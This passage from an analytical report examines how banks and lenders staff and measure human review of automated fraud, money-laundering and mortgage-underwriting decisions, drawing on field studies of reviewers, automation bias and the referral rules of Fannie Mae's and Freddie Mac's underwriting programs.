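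The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of responding to the queue, because only the fixed rule automatically blocks the highest-scoring transfers, which saves analysts' time. A bank could combine automatic blocking with a rule that responds to the queue, but none of the tested rules did both. With four analysts, the queue-aware rule initially seemed to lose less money overall, but ten further runs did not confirm this.

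The analysts' speed and accuracy are assumptions too. The simulated analysts stop 85% of account takeovers but only 55% of scams in which the victim authorized the payment, and they refuse 3% of legitimate transfers. Different assumptions could change how many analysts a bank needs before the fixed rule performs better.

### Dividing the queue among reviewers

Once the team's capacity is fixed, someone still has to decide which analyst gets each case. The two main attempts to optimize these assignments for fraud, both from researchers at Feedzai and in Lisbon, used synthetic analysts, which are programs that make errors at rates the researchers chose.

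*FiFAR* has 50 analysts. Its simplest method declines the 5% of applications with the highest scores, assigns the next highest to analysts at random until they have no capacity left, and accepts the rest. Two other methods first predict which mistakes each analyst would make. With the full range of analysts, the simplest method had the lowest cost of errors, perhaps because the training data contained too few frauds to predict individual mistakes well. Predicting mistakes did help when every analyst had a simpler pattern of errors, such as following the model's score closely.

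Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, which tested a method called DeCCaF with teams of nine synthetic analysts. DeCCaF learns from past cases that only one analyst reviewed, which removes one of the obstacles to learning to defer described in the previous section. It estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each case, then assigns a whole batch at once without exceeding anyone's workload. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and outperformed the main rival method in five of six scenarios. Neither method was clearly better in the sixth.

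These results concern who should review a case. They provide little evidence about how many cases people should review, because the DeCCaF experiments gave about a tenth of the alerts to each analyst and a tenth to the software in every scenario. The experiments also can't show that human review is worth having, because the analysts were synthetic and the researchers decided how good they would be. A firm that adopted such a method would also have to change how it appraises staff. Alves and colleagues point out that the best analyst might get the hardest cases and appear to perform badly, and they suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases for comparison.

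### How many orders merchants review

The Merchant Risk Council, an association for payments and fraud professionals, provides the longest-running survey evidence on review rates in online retail. According to Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), merchants screened 21% of orders manually in the latest survey, down from 25% in the 2024 edition, while the share screened digitally rose from 51% to 54%. The research firm B2B International surveyed 1,278 people in 37 countries in November and December 2025. Visa Acceptance Solutions and Verifi, which sell payment and fraud services, co-sponsored the survey.

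The report describes the fall as statistically significant, but it may reflect a change in the sample rather than in what individual merchants do. For 2026, the organizers included more merchants from Europe and Latin America and fewer from North America and Asia. The mix matters a good deal because merchants' practices differ. Council members, for example, screen 83% of their orders digitally, against 52% for other large merchants, and review far fewer by hand. Only fraud professionals answer these questions, and the 2024 survey had 499 of them, according to Visa's *2025 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2025). The 2026 report also describes the 25% inconsistently, once as a share of orders and once as a share of merchants. The comparison with digital screening suggests that it is a share of orders.

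If the fall is real, better software is not the obvious explanation. If a merchant's model had become good enough to clear the doubtful orders, reviewers would see fewer but riskier orders and decline a larger share of them. But reviewers decline 18% of the orders they screen, which Visa calls consistent with past years, and the share of accepted orders that turned out to be fraudulent rose from 3.0% to 3.5% in a year.

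Pressure to cut costs is a more likely cause of the falling review rate. The proportion of merchants whose main aim in fraud management is to minimize costs rose from 10% in 2024 to 29% in 2026, and 52% expect their spending on fraud staff to stay flat or fall over the next two years. As with the firm whose volume doubled while its team stayed the same size, the review rate can fall for years while many cases are still worth reviewing.

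### Money-laundering alerts

Banks also use software to look for money laundering. Its alerts usually concern a pattern in a customer's past transactions, and a reviewer decides whether the bank should report it to the authorities. The money has often moved already, so an unread alert joins a backlog instead of expiring. The bank rarely bears the loss from the crime, so it can't rank alerts by its own expected loss, and it has a commercial reason to set the cutoffs high and keep the review team small.

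Supervisors have objected to setting alert thresholds by the number of reviewers. Under the 2014 edition of the manual for US bank examiners, published by the interagency council FFIEC, a bank should be able to explain its thresholds and why they suit its risks. Its staffing should reflect its risk and transaction volume, and it should not tailor the number of alerts solely to its existing staff. In 2018, federal prosecutors in New York charged U.S. Bancorp with failings that included, between 2009 and 2014, capping alerts according to staffing levels rather than risk. The bank's penalties totaled $613 million.

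For these alerts, the bank therefore has to work out the number of analysts from the cutoffs, rather than the reverse. If cutoffs that the bank can defend produce 600 alerts a month, and each takes two hours to review, the bank needs 1,200 hours of work a month, or eight analysts at 150 hours each. If the number of alerts doubles, it needs 16 analysts or evidence that some of the alerts aren't worth having. Such evidence often comes from sampling cases on either side of the cutoff, a method related to random audits.

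A high false-alert rate does not reliably show how many money-laundering alerts were wrong. Software vendors often quote rates above 90%, but these usually count every alert that the bank closed without filing a report, and a reviewer with a long backlog may close a case too quickly. Even a report records only a suspicion, and the bank seldom learns whether it was right, whereas a fraud team can check its decisions against later chargebacks. If 95 of 100 money-laundering alerts lead nowhere, the bank still has to decide whether the other five justify 200 hours of work, and a useful report to the police has no market price.

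## How well people decide the cases referred to them

A review band is worthwhile only if reviewers improve on what would have happened without them, and field studies disagree about whether they do. A second review of risky mortgages at a European bank cut defaults by more than half. At a large American auto lender, loans made by software were more profitable than those made by underwriters. Both results can be right, because the reviewers had different incentives, information and cases.

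### Reviewers with opposing incentives

The mortgage result comes from *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015), which uses about 75,000 applications from 2008 to 2011. A loan officer entered each applicant's details, and the bank's system calculated a rating and a loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the price of the home). Officers could approve the safer loans on their own, but a risk manager made the final decision on the riskier 11%.

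Berg used the cutoff to isolate the effect of review. From May 2009, for loans covering 90% to 100% of the home's value, applications rated 6 needed a risk manager's approval, while otherwise similar ones rated 5 did not. In the 2014 working paper, Berg estimates that review lowered the two-year default rate near this cutoff by 2.8 percentage points, from 4.36%. In a separate comparison of the same kinds of loan before and after the rule changed, the odds of default fell by nearly 60%.

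Officers could manipulate an application to avoid review. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, found widespread manipulation of ratings by officers whose pay depended on loan volume. Berg corrected for this by using the details officers first entered, which reduced the estimated effect only slightly.

The risk managers worked from the same documents as the officers and never spoke to borrowers, so they knew no more than the officers did. But the bank paid officers by volume and risk managers a fixed salary, and it blamed risk managers when too many loans defaulted. The risk managers rejected one application that left out the cost of refurbishing an old house, an omission the officer had a financial incentive to overlook.

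The risk managers still approved about 80% of the applications they reviewed. To halve the default rate by rejections alone, the rejected fifth would have to be three times as risky as the average application. Some of the effect may therefore have come before the review, because a loan officer who expects a sceptical reader may drop a weak application or renegotiate it. Berg compares risk managers to the devil's advocate in the Catholic Church, who rarely defeated a proposed saint but whose presence, in Berg's view, kept the proposers honest. The loan figures fit this explanation: 43% of unreviewed applications ended in a loan but only 28% of reviewed ones, a bigger gap than a 20% rejection rate would produce. However, riskier applicants may also differ in other ways.

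Fewer defaults don't help the bank if it also turns away profitable borrowers, but Berg's rough calculation suggests that the lost loans would have been unprofitable. It implies that 10% of them would have defaulted over two years (the working paper gives 15%, apparently by mistake), twice the average rate of 5%. About 70% of a defaulted loan is recoverable, so the expected loss is about 1.5% a year, more than the bank's margin of about 1%.

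However, the comparison is with a loan officer who wanted to lend, not with software deciding alone. A second review probably adds less when the first decision-maker earns no commission.

### Information the model lacks

Reviewers can also help by using information the model lacks. Costello, Down and Mehta tested this in *Machine + Man* (2019) with 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. All used a platform whose neural network recommended a credit line for each customer. A randomly chosen half also got a slider for raising or lowering the recommended amount, with an instruction to use their expertise and private information. Their lending then moved away from the recommendations by 18% more than the control group's, and over the next two months late payments by their customers fell by 13% more.

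The gain came from private companies with no social media accounts. For public companies, and for private ones with accounts, the extra discretion made no detectable difference, perhaps because the model already had most of the useful information. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, lenders with the slider had worse payment results than the control group. But their total orders also grew by 68% more, so some may have accepted the risk to win sales, which would look like bad judgment to a team that considered only late payments.

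The experiment lasted only two months, and Costello and colleagues did not preregister their subgroups. The control group could also depart somewhat from the recommendations, so the experiment measures the value of giving people more discretion, not the value of involving people at all.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, similarly found that radiologists did not perform better on average when shown an AI prediction, but did when given information that the AI lacked.

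Reviewers can have both private information and bad incentives. At a Chinese small-business lender, loan officers see the AI model's recommendation, hold a half-hour online meeting with the applicant and then decide. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with what the model's terms would have earned. The officers' changes increased profit in 52% of cases, but on average they reduced it by about 0.5% of the amount lent. Officers did better when their notes recorded facts such as family support or the story behind a lawsuit, and worse when they had personal ties to the borrower or decided late on a Friday, when weekly targets were due.

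These are correlations, and the sample contains only approved loans. It leaves out bad loans that the model would have approved but an officer refused, so the average may understate what the officers contribute.

### Cases the model finds hard

An auto-lending experiment gives a reason to doubt that people should decide the cases about which a model is least certain, as review bands usually assume. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) describes how a top-ten US auto lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications, half to software and half to underwriters. About 140,000 became loans. The software's loans were 10.2% more profitable, with a profit rate of about 29% against 26.4%, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower. The software also charged 0.44 percentage points more interest, so part of its advantage came from pricing.

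Incentives explain some of the gap. The lender required an exception and a higher rate when a risky borrower's loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Underwriters were bidding against other lenders, so they had reason to set risky borrowers' loans just below that limit. Three years later, the default rate on loans just below the limit was 8 points lower for the software's loans than for the underwriters'. The European bank had assigned someone to resist this kind of pressure.

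Jansen and colleagues also ranked loans by complexity, defined as the expected size of the error in predicting default. According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, underwriters and software performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters did worse on riskier and more complex loans, while the software's results stayed relatively stable. This supports the objection behind learning to defer, that the cases hardest for the model may also be hard for the reviewer. A firm should therefore measure its reviewers' catch and pass rates inside the band, not on a mixture of easy and hard cases.

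The software's advantage may also depend on the future resembling its training data. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, studied about 180,000 car loans from Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies, near credit scores at which automated approval suddenly became more common. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, automated and human underwriting performed about equally there. Afterwards, automated loans were 9.1 percentage points more likely to default within two years. That difference is very large compared with the sample's average default rate of 1.4%, and its direction is more believable than its size. It applies only to the borrowers, about 8 in 100, for whom the side of the cutoff they fell on determined whether software or a person underwrote the loan.

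Khoei attributes this to underwriters making smaller and shorter loans in response to the crisis, while the models did not adjust. Lenders that used both methods shifted only a few more loans to people, because they had too few underwriters and couldn't quickly hire more. A lender that wants human judgment in the next crisis therefore has to keep paying underwriters in years when they add no measurable benefit.

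### Following the recommendation

A reviewer who has useful information may still defer to the software, a tendency researchers call *automation bias*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes the usual distinction between errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system didn't flag. A fraud analyst who clears a stolen card because its score is only 66 makes an error of commission.

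The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a favorable view of AI also corrected fewer. Many review screens discourage corrections by requiring a written reason to disagree but only one click to agree.

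It is less clear how far such results apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. In the studies that gave experts a realistic version of their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging, but online workers hurry because they are paid by the task, and a daily quota also gives a company's reviewers a reason to hurry.

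One way to reduce over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, is to have reviewers record a decision before they see the system's recommendation. Explaining the recommendation helps mainly when checking the answer is easier than working it out, and it can make people more trusting.

In a field experiment by Tian Lu and colleagues, loan evaluators made better decisions when they could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that these evaluators disagreed with the algorithm about as often as those who could not see the factors, but were right more often when they did. They noticed when the algorithm's reasons contradicted one another, and they wrongly rejected fewer borrowers without approving significantly more bad loans. Disagreeing too often made decisions worse. Lu's interview gives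 no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much a lender would gain. A companion study, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, found that people achieved a lower default rate than the machine alone when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations.

The two remedies can work together. A reviewer could commit to a first decision, then see the score and the reasons and revise the decision if they wish. This takes longer, but the firm learns how often the software changes the reviewer's mind and whether those changes improve the decisions.

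### Missing rare errors

Rarity also makes people more likely to miss what they are looking for. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a simplified version of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up searching sooner when tools were that rare.

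If reviewers behaved the same way, a model that cut its wrong recommendations from 10% to 1% would leave them fewer errors to find, but they would be more likely to miss each one.

The analogy is limited because the volunteers glanced at artificial images and faced no consequences for a miss, whereas a loan reviewer spends several minutes on a file with a known structure. A review band also concentrates doubtful cases. Merchants decline 18% of the orders they review, so fraud in their queues is far more common than one in a hundred. The effect matters more for money-laundering alerts, most of which lead to no further action, and for reviewers who confirm refusals that are almost always right.

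Wolfe and colleagues found a partial remedy in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). Short retraining sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again. Fraud and lending teams could run similar sessions using closed cases with known outcomes.

### Reviewing in a hurry

At the Chinese lender, officers added slightly less value during the busiest hours and in the half hour before dinner. Case complexity, measured by whether the applicant had borrowed elsewhere and whether the officer knew the applicant's industry, had a larger effect. In July 2024 the lender began to count defaults explicitly when it evaluated officers. After that, personal ties harmed officers' decisions less, but complexity and fatigue harmed them more, perhaps because the officers were trying to weigh more things at once.

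A firm that widens its review band without hiring more reviewers can stop less fraud than before. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 payments a day, of which 20 are fraudulent, and catches 80% of the frauds, or 16. A manager then adds 100 lower-risk payments, of which five are fraudulent. If the reviewer now has half as long for each payment and catches only 60% of the 25 frauds, the total falls to 15.

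### Whether human oversight legitimizes faulty systems

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by technology and public policy researcher Ben Green, examines 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial systems and to blame the human overseer when they fail. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. Both the justification and the evidence would undergo public review before the algorithm is adopted.

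The main counterargument is that some reviewers do catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault sometimes made the software display the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Berg's risk managers had the final say, usually took a day or two to decide and earned nothing extra for approving a loan.

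These cases show that oversight can work under good conditions, but Green's target is a rule that requires a person and says nothing about the conditions. His demand for evidence is compatible with the reply, since an agency with capable reviewers should be able to prove it. (What the law counts as meaningful involvement is a matter for a later section.)

His point about legitimacy holds even if the reviewers are excellent, because they can correct only the cases that reach them. System B in the first section had perfect reviewers and still made 136 errors, all in payments that nobody reviewed. An agency that answered complaints about those errors by pointing to its reviewers would mislead the public.

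### What a low override rate means

Organizations often cite the override rate as evidence about their reviewers. A low rate may mean that the software is nearly always right or that the reviewers approve whatever it recommends. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that reviewers correct, and f the share of right ones that they mistakenly overturn. The override rate is then

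ec + (1 − e)f.

One number can't determine three unknowns. The hypothetical teams below each review 1,000 recommendations and override 40 of them, or 4%.

| Team | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 200 | 32 | 8 | 176 |
| C | 50 | 2 | 38 | 86 |

Team A removes most of the software's errors. Team B misses most of them, and Team C, which overrides at random, leaves more errors than the software would have made alone. A high override rate is just as ambiguous. The model had recommended denying 61% of the loans that the Chinese lender's officers approved, and on average the officers' changes slightly reduced profit. In Lu's experiment, the quality of overrides improved while their number barely changed. The override rate also doesn't measure any deterrent effect like the one Berg suspects, where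 people submit better applications because they expect a review.

*Seeded errors* measure c directly. The firm puts closed cases with known outcomes into the queue, attaches wrong recommendations to them and counts how many the reviewers correct. Closed cases with right recommendations measure f. The samples need to be fairly large, because if reviewers correct 40 of 50 seeded errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Seeding also makes errors more common, which the Wolfe experiments suggest may lead reviewers to catch a larger share of them than they normally would. A firm can only seed the kinds of mistake it already knows about.

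In a *blind second review*, a second person decides a random sample of reviewed cases without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. This can find unfamiliar mistakes. If the first reviewers agree with the software 96% of the time and the blind reviewers only 85%, the first reviewers are probably deferring to it. But the blind reviewers may be wrong, so someone has to check the disagreements against later outcomes or, if there are none, refer them to a more senior panel.

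The distinction matters most when a firm is deciding whether to stop reviewing. All three teams have a 4% override rate, so a manager who sees only that figure has the same case for dismissing each of them. But dismissing Team A would raise the firm's errors from 10 to 50 per 1,000 cases, while dismissing Team C would lower them from 86 to 50.

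## Mortgage referrals at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy most conventional home loans from American lenders and package them into securities. Neither company lends to homebuyers, but lenders follow the companies' rules so that they can sell loans to them. Each company runs a program that scores a mortgage application and recommends whether the lender should approve it. Fannie Mae's is Desktop Underwriter (DU), and Freddie Mac's is Loan Product Advisor, formerly Loan Prospector. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that lenders used one or the other for around two-thirds of the mortgages they made in 2023. *Denial Rates in GSE AU Declined Slightly in 2023* (Bancroft, 2024) reports that DU accounted for 72.6% of the mortgages made that year after an approval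 from either program.

If the program does not approve an application, the lender can still have a person judge the risk from the file (*manual underwriting*). Lenders have had this option for about thirty years, so it is a useful case of how human review changes over time.

### How a file moves through the system

A loan officer collects the applicant's pay stubs, tax returns and account statements and enters the application into Desktop Underwriter (DU). DU considers late payments, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, debt payments relative to income, and the savings the borrower will have left, among other factors, according to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024). It is not allowed to use race or neighborhood. DU returns a recommendation and a findings report, which can include what Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* calls "potential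 red flag" messages about inconsistencies in the file.

An underwriter at the lender makes the final decision even when the program recommends approval, and may refuse the loan if the applicant's income can't be verified or the appraisal is low. The review rate in mortgage lending is therefore close to 100%, although software does most of the credit risk assessment. Software also influences how closely the underwriter reviews a loan. TENA's *Fannie Mae Issues Selling Guide Announcement SEL-2026-06* summarizes a 2026 clarification on borrowers who are only authorized users of some accounts on their credit report. If such a borrower is approved, the lender need not investigate their credit history further unless DU requires it.

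Suppose a couple's application omits a savings account, and DU returns "Refer with Caution", its recommendation for loans it considers too risky. Fannie Mae's *Refer with Caution* (2019) sets out what the lender should do next:

- check that the income, assets and debts in the submission are accurate and complete
- check the credit report for errors
- look for relevant information that was not in the submission, such as an illness that explains missed payments

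The lender finds the savings account, adds it and resubmits the file. If DU now recommends approval, the couple's application proceeds like any other. If it returns Refer with Caution again, the lender may underwrite the loan manually if Fannie Mae accepts manual underwriting for that type of loan.

Resubmission lets a loan officer correct honest mistakes, but also try different numbers until the program approves the loan. Officers at the European bank in the previous section manipulated ratings similarly. To guard against this, Fannie Mae's *Invalidation of Limited Waiver of Representations and Warranties* (2015) requires the lender to search the whole file for information that is missing from the submission or contradicts it. Quality checks on samples of closed loans, covered in a later section, are another safeguard.

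### What a caution means for eligibility and liability

Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter (DU)* lists four recommendations: Approve/Eligible, Approve/Ineligible, Refer with Caution and Out of Scope. Approve/Ineligible means that the credit risk is acceptable but the loan breaks another rule, such as the limit on loan size.

Refer with Caution means that the estimated risk of serious delinquency is higher than Fannie Mae accepts for loans approved through DU, not that the estimate is uncertain. If the data were accurate, the lender cannot sell the loan to Fannie Mae as a DU loan, but may be able to sell it as a manually underwritten loan under separate and usually stricter requirements.

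The recommendation also determines who bears the cost of a mistake. A lender that sells a mortgage makes *representations and warranties*, which are promises that the loan meets the buyer's rules. If a promise is false, the buyer may force the lender to take the loan back. Fannie Mae waives some of these promises about underwriting and eligibility for Approve/Eligible loans. It does not waive them after a Refer with Caution, so a lender that approves the loan manually remains liable for its own judgment. It also does not waive them for loans that are approved but ineligible, according to its *Approve/Ineligible Recommendations* (2015).

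Freddie Mac's system works similarly. In the 1990s it rated most conventional loans "accept" or "caution", and Freddie Mac would buy a "caution" loan only after manual underwriting. Homebuyer.com's summary *Freddie Mac Guidelines* describes the same division today. An "Accept" relieves the lender of some liability, and a "Caution" requires a full manual review that finds strengths to offset the risks.

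On paper, both companies therefore have a one-sided queue, because the software can approve a borrower's credit risk but cannot refuse the borrower. In practice, the queue is one-sided only if the lender is willing to review referred loans manually.

### Automating the old rules or replacing them

In the early 1990s, underwriters still assessed most mortgages by hand, and lenders had to add underwriters quickly whenever falling interest rates brought a wave of refinancing. Freddie Mac began piloting Loan Prospector in early 1994 and released it in 1995. Fannie Mae introduced Desktop Underwriter (DU) on a similar schedule.

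Johnson and Tzur-Ilan point out that the two programs initially automated different things. Loan Prospector used new rules based on statistical analysis of how past loans had performed, while early versions of DU mostly applied Fannie Mae's existing manual guidelines. (A third system, which the lender Countrywide introduced in 1993, imitated the decisions of its expert underwriters.)

The difference affected which borrowers counted as exceptions. Manual guidelines typically limited debt payments to 36% of income, with some discretion. A program that simply enforced the limit would refer a borrower whose payments were 45% of income, even one with excellent credit and a large down payment. Loan Prospector could weigh these factors against each other, and according to a 1996 account, it accepted ratios as high as 72%.

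To measure the effect of the new rules, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared early users of Loan Prospector with early users of DU from 1992 to 1996, before DU adopted similar rules. Both groups had automated, so the comparison largely removes the effect of automation. Lenders mostly chose the system of the company they already sold loans to, so it is less likely that those planning to lend more chose Loan Prospector for that reason. The share of loans larger than 2.5 times the borrower's income rose by about 2 percentage points more among Loan Prospector users, from an average of 22%. The effect was close to zero for loans that the new rules were unlikely to apply to, such as those insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA).

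By comparison, automation saved little time, with early users closing loans about four days sooner than similar lenders with neither system. The looser rules also affected house prices, which rose by an extra 1.8% over three years where early Loan Prospector users' market share was one standard deviation higher. Prices also moved more closely together in counties whose lenders used the same systems. A change to DU or Loan Prospector affects thousands of loan decisions across the country at once, whereas a fraud team that misjudges its cutoff mainly harms its own firm.

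Lenders were slow to adopt the programs, partly because of the cost. A Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in late 1995, and one lender's representative said, "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective." In the first half of 1997, lenders put less than a quarter of eligible loans through either program. Usage jumped during the refinancing boom of 1998 and settled at just over 60% in 2001. The timing suggests that the programs spread more because lenders were short of underwriters than because lenders found that the programs predicted default better.

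### Underwriters compared with Loan Prospector

The programs' predictions did look better than people's in an early comparison by Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002), which *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) reproduces. The comparison covers nearly 1,000 loans that a major lender made in 1993 and 1994 under an affordable housing program. People had rated the loans manually, and the researchers later rescored them with the 1995 and 2000 versions of Loan Prospector. The table shows how often each group fell 90 days behind on payments, where 1.0 is the average for the whole sample.

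| Loan Prospector's rating | Underwriters' rating | 1995 version: share of loans | 1995 version: delinquency | 2000 version: share of loans | 2000 version: delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24% | 0.21 | 45% | 0.66 |
| Accept | Caution | 21% | 0.21 | 43% | 0.75 |
| Caution | Caution | 28% | 1.52 | 6% | 2.55 |
| Caution | Accept | 28% | 1.75 | 7% | 3.52 |

Across the combined rows, the loans that underwriters rated "accept" fell behind at 1.03 times the average rate and those they rated "caution" at 0.96 times, so their ratings did no better than chance. They also did no better on the loans that Loan Prospector would have referred. The ones underwriters accepted performed slightly worse than the ones they didn't, though the difference was not statistically significant.

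There are reasons not to generalize from this. The sample excludes applicants whom the underwriters had rejected, who may have been the worst risks. The underwriters were not re-examining flagged files, with time to ask about an illness or a missing account. The researchers also worked for Freddie Mac, which sold the system.

The comparison also casts doubt on the link that Gates and colleagues draw in the same paper between Loan Prospector's rising accept rate and its improving predictions. In this sample, the accept rate rose from 45% with the 1995 version to 87% with the 2000 version, but the delinquency rate among accepted loans also rose, from about 0.2 times the average to 0.7 times. On balance, the extra loans were about 1.2 times as likely to become delinquent as the average loan in the sample. Better prediction alone would not have that effect, so Freddie Mac must also have accepted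 more risk. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's evidence supports this, since by 1999 both companies were buying loans with high debt payments in a much broader set of cases than before.

### How often the programs refer an application

A referral rate can be calculated in at least three ways, which can give very different results. For example, a lender might receive 100 applications, of which its program approves 80 and refers 20. The lender corrects and resubmits 15 of the 20, and the program approves 10 of those and refers the other five again. Of the 90 applications now approved, 78 become loans, as do two of the 10 still referred.

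| Way of counting | Calculation | Referral rate |
|---|---|---|
| Per submission | 25 of 115 | 22% |
| Per application, final recommendation | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Per loan made | 2 of 80 | 2.5% |

The referral rate per submission reflects how carefully the lender enters data as well as how risky its applicants are. The rate per loan made excludes applicants who were referred and then refused.

The best available figures come from Gates and colleagues and from Bhutta and colleagues, who used the confidential version of the data that lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). Since 2018, lenders have also had to report the program's recommendation.

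| Group | System | Share without an approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 applications, low- and moderate-income households | Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 48% |
| The same applications | Loan Prospector, 2002 version | 17% |
| 2002 applications, other households | Loan Prospector, 2002 version | 10% |
| 2018–2019 applications, Black applicants | DU, Loan Product Advisor or the FHA's system | under 18% |
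| 2018–2019 applications, White applicants | DU, Loan Product Advisor or the FHA's system | under 8% |
| 2018–2019 loans that lenders kept instead of selling | All systems | about 10% |

The rates in the first three rows all come from rescoring applications from 2002, so the 48% was not observed in 1995. The row below it covers the same applicants, so the large difference between the two rates is due to the version of the program.

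Bhutta and colleagues found that in 2018 and 2019 lenders denied every group more often than the programs did. Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants, so the programs must have withheld approval from less than 18% and 8% of these groups. The programs' figures also count approved but ineligible loans as not approved, so the true referral rates were lower still. However, the data leave out people who withdrew, perhaps after learning of a referral, and people without a valid credit score.

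The last row is a rate per loan made, which is probably higher than the rate for all loans because a loan the program did not approve is harder to sell. Bancroft reports that denial rates in the two companies' automated underwriting fell slightly in 2023, although a denial rate is not a referral rate.

None of these sources gives a rate per submission. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could calculate one, since every submission goes through their systems. The rate would show how much apparent risk disappears once someone corrects the data, and making those corrections is arguably the most useful thing people do with a referral.

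Newer versions of Loan Prospector clearly referred far fewer applications between 1995 and 2002. It is uncertain whether the referral rate kept falling after 2002, because the later figures cover different programs and group applicants by race instead of income.

### When a referral amounts to a refusal

In the 1990s, some lenders put every application through one of the programs and manually underwrote those it did not accept. Other lenders now have no second step. eLEND's *Program Guidelines Fannie Mae Standard Wholesale* (2025) permit neither manual underwriting nor loans with a Refer with Caution recommendation. At such a lender, that recommendation is in effect a refusal, because no underwriter has the authority to reach a different conclusion about the risk.

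An older policy page from AFR, apparently part of the same company, rules out manual underwriting for loans to be sold to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac but allows it for loans backed by the FHA or the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company therefore seems to have had people who could underwrite manually and to have chosen not to use them for conventional loans.

A rough calculation shows why a lender might refuse referred applications instead of underwriting them manually. If the lender earns $3,000 on each loan, manual underwriting costs $1,000 per application, and one referred application in three becomes a loan, then underwriting costs $3,000 per loan made, which cancels the earnings. If the buyer also returns 2% of these loans, at a loss of $50,000 each, the lender loses an average of another $1,000 per loan. Manual underwriting then loses money even if most of the loans turn out well.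 The lender's accounts don't include the harm to borrowers who are wrongly refused.

Refusals of this kind also occur outside the two companies' market. Windsor Mortgage's *Prime Jumbo 2 AUS Guide* (2026) covers loans that may be too large for Fannie Mae to buy, yet it requires a DU approval of the credit risk and does not allow a "Caution". Its loans get no relief from liability in return. Windsor Mortgage is thus using a cutoff that Fannie Mae chose for a different set of loans.

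Such an applicant can still try a lender that underwrites manually. But the applicant may not know that these lenders exist, or that the first lender refused the loan as a matter of policy, without anyone assessing the application.

### Stricter standards at the lender

Lenders can also refuse applicants whom the program approves. Many add their own requirements, called *overlays*, such as a higher minimum credit score. They do this partly because they fear having to buy loans back, since they can still be liable for a loan the program approved.

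Bhutta and colleagues studied nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019 to find out whether these departures disadvantaged minority applicants. Lenders denied Black applicants about 9 percentage points more often than White applicants. Among applicants with the same program recommendation, the gap was 4.3 points, and it fell to 2 points after also controlling for credit score, debts, loan size, income and other factors. With the same controls, the gaps for Hispanic and Asian applicants were about 1 point. A well-known study of lending in the early 1990s had found gaps of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

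The remaining gap appears both among applicants the program had approved, where lenders were somewhat more likely to refuse minority applicants, and among those it had not approved, where lenders were somewhat more likely to approve White applicants.

This gap could reflect discrimination or risks that the data do not record, such as low savings. Bhutta and colleagues favor the second explanation for at least part of the gap. Among the 100 largest lenders, those that were stricter with White applicants also had larger unexplained gaps, while the least strict had gaps close to zero. Loans from stricter lenders also performed better than the recorded data would predict, which suggests that these lenders were screening for real risks missing from the data.

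The evidence is strongest for Black applicants. The programs, which cannot use race, withheld approval from them 1.5 percentage points more often than from White applicants with similar recorded characteristics, so the programs were detecting some additional risk. There was almost no such difference for Hispanic and Asian applicants, so any extra risk that explains their gaps would have to come from something the programs don't assess, perhaps how well applicants could document their income. The comparison between lenders also cannot fully rule out the possibility that strict lenders leave more decisions to staff discretion, which would allow more bias.

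Even if lenders apply the same overlays to everyone, the overlays can exclude more minority applicants. Bhutta and colleagues question whether these stricter standards are entirely justified when the government takes on most of the credit risk. When an organization relies on someone else's program, the published cutoff may not be the one applicants face.

### Changes to score requirements in 2025 and 2026

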